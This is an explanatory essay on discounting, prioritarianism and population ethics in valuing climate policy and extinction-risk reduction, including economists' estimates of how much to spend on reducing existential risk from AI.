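In the published version of *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017) used the RICE model to test how giving priority to the worse off affects climate policy. They compared a discounted utilitarian criterion with an additive prioritarian one that has no pure time preference. In the main comparison, ρ is 1% for the utilitarian criterion, γ is 1 for the prioritarian one, and η varies from 0 to 3 for both. They set the zero point of well-being at $500 of consumption a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, so their γ is on a different scale from the one above.

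The 2016 draft illustrates γ with two people, one of whom has twice the well-being of the other. With γ = 1, a small transfer to the worse-off person is worthwhile even if half of it is lost on the way. With γ = 3, up to 87.5% can be lost. Surveys give little guidance on the right value. In a Finnish study that Adler and colleagues cite, the median inequality aversion, which combines γ and η, was below 0.5 when people judged a transfer with losses and above 3 when they chose between income distributions.

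If Americans pay, the prioritarian social cost of carbon is between $2,000 and $5,100 per ton of carbon dioxide, in 2015 dollars. It is much lower if Africans pay, or if all regions pay in proportion to their consumption. Whoever pays, the prioritarian estimate is higher than the utilitarian one when η is at least 0.5, though the two converge as η rises.

The comparison also removes pure time preference, which raises the estimates, so priority alone doesn't explain why they are higher. If Africans pay, a higher γ lowers the estimate, because Africa today is poorer than any region will be in the model's future. The estimates become extreme when η and ρ are both zero, but a γ of only 0.3 prevents this. This fits Adler and Treich's argument that priority protects the present generation from making huge sacrifices for richer descendants.

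RICE has only one scenario, and every region grows in it. The study therefore can't show how priority to the worst off affects the rate when growth is uncertain, and most of the case for a negative rate depends on that uncertainty. With one scenario, φ′(E) also cancels out, so the additive criterion and the equally distributed equivalent give the same estimates.

### Objections to judging only final outcomes

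The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fairness can depend on the chances people had. Suppose a government can give Ana 4 and Ben 1, or toss a coin to decide who gets 4. The coin toss seems fairer, but E is 2.25 whoever gets 4, so the ex post criterion ranks the two options equally. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that the measure of well-being could include the value of having had a chance. They add that it is hard to specify how evaluating one scenario should take account of the others. Ex ante evaluation also risks inconsistency over time, because someone who prefers a toss to handing Ana the prize has the same reason to toss again after Ana wins.

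The ex post criterion can also reject what everyone wants. Ana and Ben would both choose the rival lottery, with an expected well-being of 2.5, over a certain 2.3, but the criterion ranks the lottery lower, at 2.25. Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that everyone knows in advance that one of the two will lose. Ana and Ben agree only because they don't know which one, and they would stop agreeing once they found out. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore let unanimous preferences decide only when there is no risk or when everyone faces the same outcome. They seem right that the loser would reject the lottery, but the winner would still prefer it. Their reply shows that the agreement depends on ignorance, but favoring the loser requires a separate concern for inequality.

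A further objection is that the well-being of people a decision doesn't affect can change which option is best. Suppose Ben died long ago, and a government must choose between giving Ana a well-being of 2.38 for certain and tossing a coin that gives her 1 or 4. With the square root as φ, the toss is better if Ben's well-being was 1 (1.625 against 1.616), and the certain option is better if it was 4 (3.138 against 3.125).

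Fleurbaey and Zuber regard the principle that unaffected people are irrelevant as mainly a way to simplify evaluation, and they keep it only for choices without risk because it gives unappealing results when people's fates are linked. Suppose the same coin toss decides whether Ana and Ben each win. If Ben wins on heads, it is better for Ana to win on heads too, because they will end up equal. If Ben's fate were irrelevant, it would still be better for Ana to win on heads when Ben wins on tails, even though they would then be sure to end up unequal. This is a good reason to consider people whose luck is still undecided, but it doesn't explain why the poverty of medieval peasants should affect how much a government spends on sea walls, as it can under this criterion.

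## What does the argument imply for preventing catastrophes and extinction?

A catastrophe that leaves future people poor lowers the discount rate, but one that leaves no future people raises it. In the earlier example, the economy had an equal chance of growing or shrinking by 1% a year, η was 2, and the rate for a sure return in a century was −1.3%. If the bad scenario instead ends in extinction within the century, the only possible beneficiaries are the rich people of the good scenario, who have a 50% chance of existing. To be worthwhile, each dollar invested must then return almost $15 instead of 27 cents, and the rate is 2.7%.

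A steady yearly risk of extinction simply raises the discount rate. If humanity survives each year with probability q, Fleurbaey and Zuber show that −ln q replaces ρ in the Ramsey rule for a total utilitarian, the kind discussed so far. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, as in the *Stern Review*, adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate. A risk of 1% adds one point, which would raise the −1.3% above to −0.3%. The rate rises because there may be nobody left to benefit, though later people's well-being still counts in full.

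An average utilitarian, who cares about the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, must also add the population growth rate to the discount rate. This is the population term (1 − k)m in the revised Ramsey rule, with k = 0. If the population grows by 1% a year and the extinction risk is 0.1%, the two together add about 1.1 percentage points to the discount rate at very long horizons. The choice between total and average well-being then changes the rate ten times as much as the extinction risk does.

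### Does a higher risk of extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become less patient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. In their model, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so a planner who faces a constant population discounts the future only because of the risk of extinction. They allow an exception for projects that people believe will lower the risk itself, but this exception covers almost any project worth considering as a way to prevent extinction.

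The paradox still holds to some extent if the danger is permanent. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and at 1% only about 100. Preventing a separate, one-time catastrophe therefore saves ten times as many years at the lower risk. But if the danger is confined to the next decade, a higher risk doesn't make surviving the decade less valuable, because the survivors would still have a long future.

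### Paying to change a probability

A discount rate compares dollars in scenarios whose probabilities are fixed. A policy that makes extinction less likely changes those probabilities, without necessarily giving anyone an extra dollar in any scenario. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore propose a different measure, modeled on the value of a statistical life. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, economists divide the payment by the change in probability and value a statistical life at $10 million.

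Suppose a policy moves a small probability π from a bad scenario s to a better scenario s′, and a present person i pays an amount ε for it. Expected social welfare rises by π × [W(s′) − W(s)], where W is social welfare in a scenario. It falls by ε × E[Wᵢ], where Wᵢ is the payer's social priority and E is the average over scenarios. The policy breaks even when the two are equal:

ε/π = [W(s′) − W(s)] / E[Wᵢ]

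The right-hand side is the social value of risk reduction, the most that society may ask of this person per unit of probability.

If the same people live in both scenarios and their consumption differs only slightly, this value is close to a discounted sum of their gains. Suppose utility is logarithmic, the payer consumes 40 (in thousands of dollars), and one future person consumes 20 in the bad scenario and 21 in the better one. A dollar does the future person twice as much good as it does the payer, so the gain of 1 becomes 2 after discounting. The exact value is 40 × ln(21/20), or about 1.95.

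The approximation fails for larger differences. If the future person consumes 2 in the bad scenario and 40 in the better one, the gain of 38 is actually worth about 120. Discounting it at the bad scenario's person-to-person rate gives 760, and discounting it at the better scenario's rate gives 38. Each rate is correct for one more dollar in its own scenario, but neither gives the value of moving from one scenario to the other.

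### Is it good to add people?

Preventing extinction also changes who exists, and discounting offers no help in valuing that. Fleurbaey and Zuber use critical-level utilitarianism as an example. It counts an added person as an improvement only if that person's well-being is above a critical level. Each added person j contributes

[u(cⱼ) − u(c̄)] / u′(cᵢ)

to the social value of risk reduction, where c̄ is the consumption that yields the critical level. The table values the existence of one future person who consumes 20, with logarithmic utility and a payer who consumes 40.

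| Consumption at the critical level | Value of the added person |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | −28 |

In the first row, society may ask the payer for about $920 to raise this person's chance of existing by one percentage point. In the last row, the person's existence makes the world worse, even if they are glad to be alive.

The critical level does not affect the discount rate, because subtracting a constant from everyone's well-being leaves marginal utility unchanged. Two people who use the same discount rate for every project could therefore still disagree about whether humanity's survival has any value.

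Every critical level has an implication that is hard to accept. If the level is zero, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any population with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If the level is above zero, a large enough population with good lives below that level is worse than any population with terrible lives. Fleurbaey and Zuber do not endorse a particular level.

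A low critical level can also require very large sacrifices. Suppose there will be 100 future people for every present one, each consuming 20, unless humanity dies out after the present generation. With a critical level of 2, it would be worth cutting everyone's consumption today from 40 to 4 to lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The expected gain in well-being per present person is 0.01 × 100 × ln(20/2), which equals the ln(40/4) that each present person loses.

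In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that a prominent argument for longtermism would justify reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on this argument. They also argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

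### Strict climate policy without a negative rate

Fleurbaey and Zuber later worked with the economists Aurélie Méjean and Antonin Pottier to compare climate policies that affect how long humanity is likely to last. Their 2020 paper, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, added a risk of extinction to a model of the climate and the economy.

An earlier version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017), describes the model. The yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% up to 1°C of warming and rises by a fixed amount for each further degree. The team tried amounts from zero to one percentage point. If warming stays at 2°C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving it is 90% with no added risk, 82% if each further degree adds 0.1 points, and 33% if each adds one point.

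Méjean and colleagues compared three paths: continuing past emissions trends, limiting warming to 3°C, and limiting it to 2°C. They used no pure time preference and varied η and the weight on population size, which ranged from zero (average utilitarianism) to one (total utilitarianism). The table shows which path is best. In the last three columns, each degree of warming adds a yearly extinction risk of one in a million.

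| η | No added risk | Population weight 0 | Population weight 0.1 | Population weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 3°C | 3°C | 3°C | 2°C |
| 3 to 5 | Past trends | Past trends | 2°C | 2°C |

If warming stays at 3°C instead of 2°C for as long as humanity lasts, the added extinction risk of one in a million per year shortens humanity's expected future by about one year out of 1,000. A total utilitarian counts that as the loss of a year of life for the whole world population. Méjean and colleagues had to run the calculation over 10,000 years, because a shorter horizon leaves out much of the benefit of survival and can make doing nothing wrongly appear to be the best choice.

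In the first two columns, greater aversion to inequality favors weaker policy, since later generations are richer and can bear the damage more easily. With a population weight of 0.1, both low and high aversion favor the strictest policy. The example of the payer who consumes 40 helps to explain why. If the critical level stays at 2 but the economy grows so much that the added person consumes 4,000, that person's existence is worth about 780 to the payer with η = 0.5, 300 with η = 1 and 800 with η = 2. The value is high at a low η because the future person's riches count for a lot. At a high η those riches add little, but so does the payer's own consumption above the critical level, so giving some of it up is a small loss compared with the value of a life.

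The high-aversion half of this explanation holds only if the payer consumes well above the critical level. If the payer consumed only 2, the added person's existence would be worth about 2 with η = 2 and 1 with η = 3.

The 2020 article's abstract presents the reversal at high η as an exception, but it is the main result of *When opposites attract* (2019), a conference paper by the same team. That paper compares 250 limits on total carbon dioxide emissions, from 400 to 5,800 billion tons. With η = 2.5 and a population weight of one half, an added risk of only one in ten million per degree lowers the best limit from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tons. If each degree adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to the risk, the strictest limit is best under every ethical view the team tested. At 10 points per degree, the best policy is to emit more for the benefit of people alive now, because future generations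 will probably never exist.

No data exist for estimating the added risk, and Méjean and colleagues call their figures illustrative and tentative. They also say that extinction from climate change may be highly unlikely. The results for the smallest risks therefore depend on letting thousands of years of future lives outweigh a probability that nobody can measure.

In this model, consumption is certain and later generations are richer, so the discount rate is positive. The case for strict policy comes mainly from its effect on survival, so someone who rejects a negative discount rate could still accept it. Fleurbaey and Zuber had suggested in 2013 that reducing catastrophic risk might be the "more powerful" reason for climate policy.

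### How much is it worth paying to reduce AI risk?

Fleurbaey and Zuber's papers concern climate change, but other economists have directly valued reductions in the risk from artificial intelligence. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a formula with the same structure as theirs, dividing the well-being at stake by the payer's marginal utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that everyone alive today exists in every scenario, so their measure covers future people but not the deaths of present ones. Jones's main estimate, by contrast, counts only people alive today.

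Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. In his baseline, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. With η = 2 and well-being discounted at about 1% a year, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

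| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

The discount rate matters much less than these assumptions. Removing it for the ten years before the danger strikes would raise the value of survival by about 11%, whereas the assumptions in the last row triple it.

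The effectiveness of spending is the weakest point, since there is no evidence on how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones ran ten million simulations with initial risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of effectiveness. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These risks are low compared with a survey he cites, in which the median AI researcher put existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The simulations support substantial spending, but only on the assumption that some of it works.

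Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) estimates how much extinction risk is acceptable in return for faster growth. It compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with AI-driven growth of 10% that carries a one-time risk of extinction. With nearly logarithmic utility, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. With η = 2, the limit is 4.9%, because extra consumption adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich. If AI also halves death rates, that limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does.

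Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), revised in April 2026, extends this work to several ways in which AI could go wrong. In one calculation, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but is certain to cause extinction at a known date. With η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, building it is worthwhile only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 1%, the minimum is 613 years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that current investment is far too small.

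But a lower discount rate doesn't always favor caution. Growiec and Prettner find that if the risk is immediate and utility is logarithmic, a more patient planner accepts more risk, because the gains from rapid growth last a long time. But Jones finds that if η is above 1 and death rates don't improve, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does, even if AI makes consumption infinite.

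### When the survivors are rich

Fleurbaey and Zuber's case for a negative rate requires beneficiaries who are poorer than the payers. If AI makes the survivors rich, the rate is high. Suppose consumption grows continuously at 10% a year for 20 years, from 40 for the payer to about 296 for the future person. With logarithmic utility and no pure time preference, the discount rate is 10%, so an ordinary investment for that person would have to return more than $7 on the dollar to be worthwhile.

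The same growth makes the person's existence more valuable. With a critical level of 2, their existence is worth about 200 to the payer, compared with 92 for someone who consumes 20. A government could therefore be right both to reject a fund to benefit these people and to spend heavily to ensure they exist.

A negative rate could still apply to preparations for a future in which AI leaves people alive but poor. Growiec and Prettner describe a world where people depend on AI to survive until it stops working, and must then rebuild with whatever technology they can recover. Stores of tools and technical knowledge would be most useful then, when their users would be much poorer than the people who paid for them.
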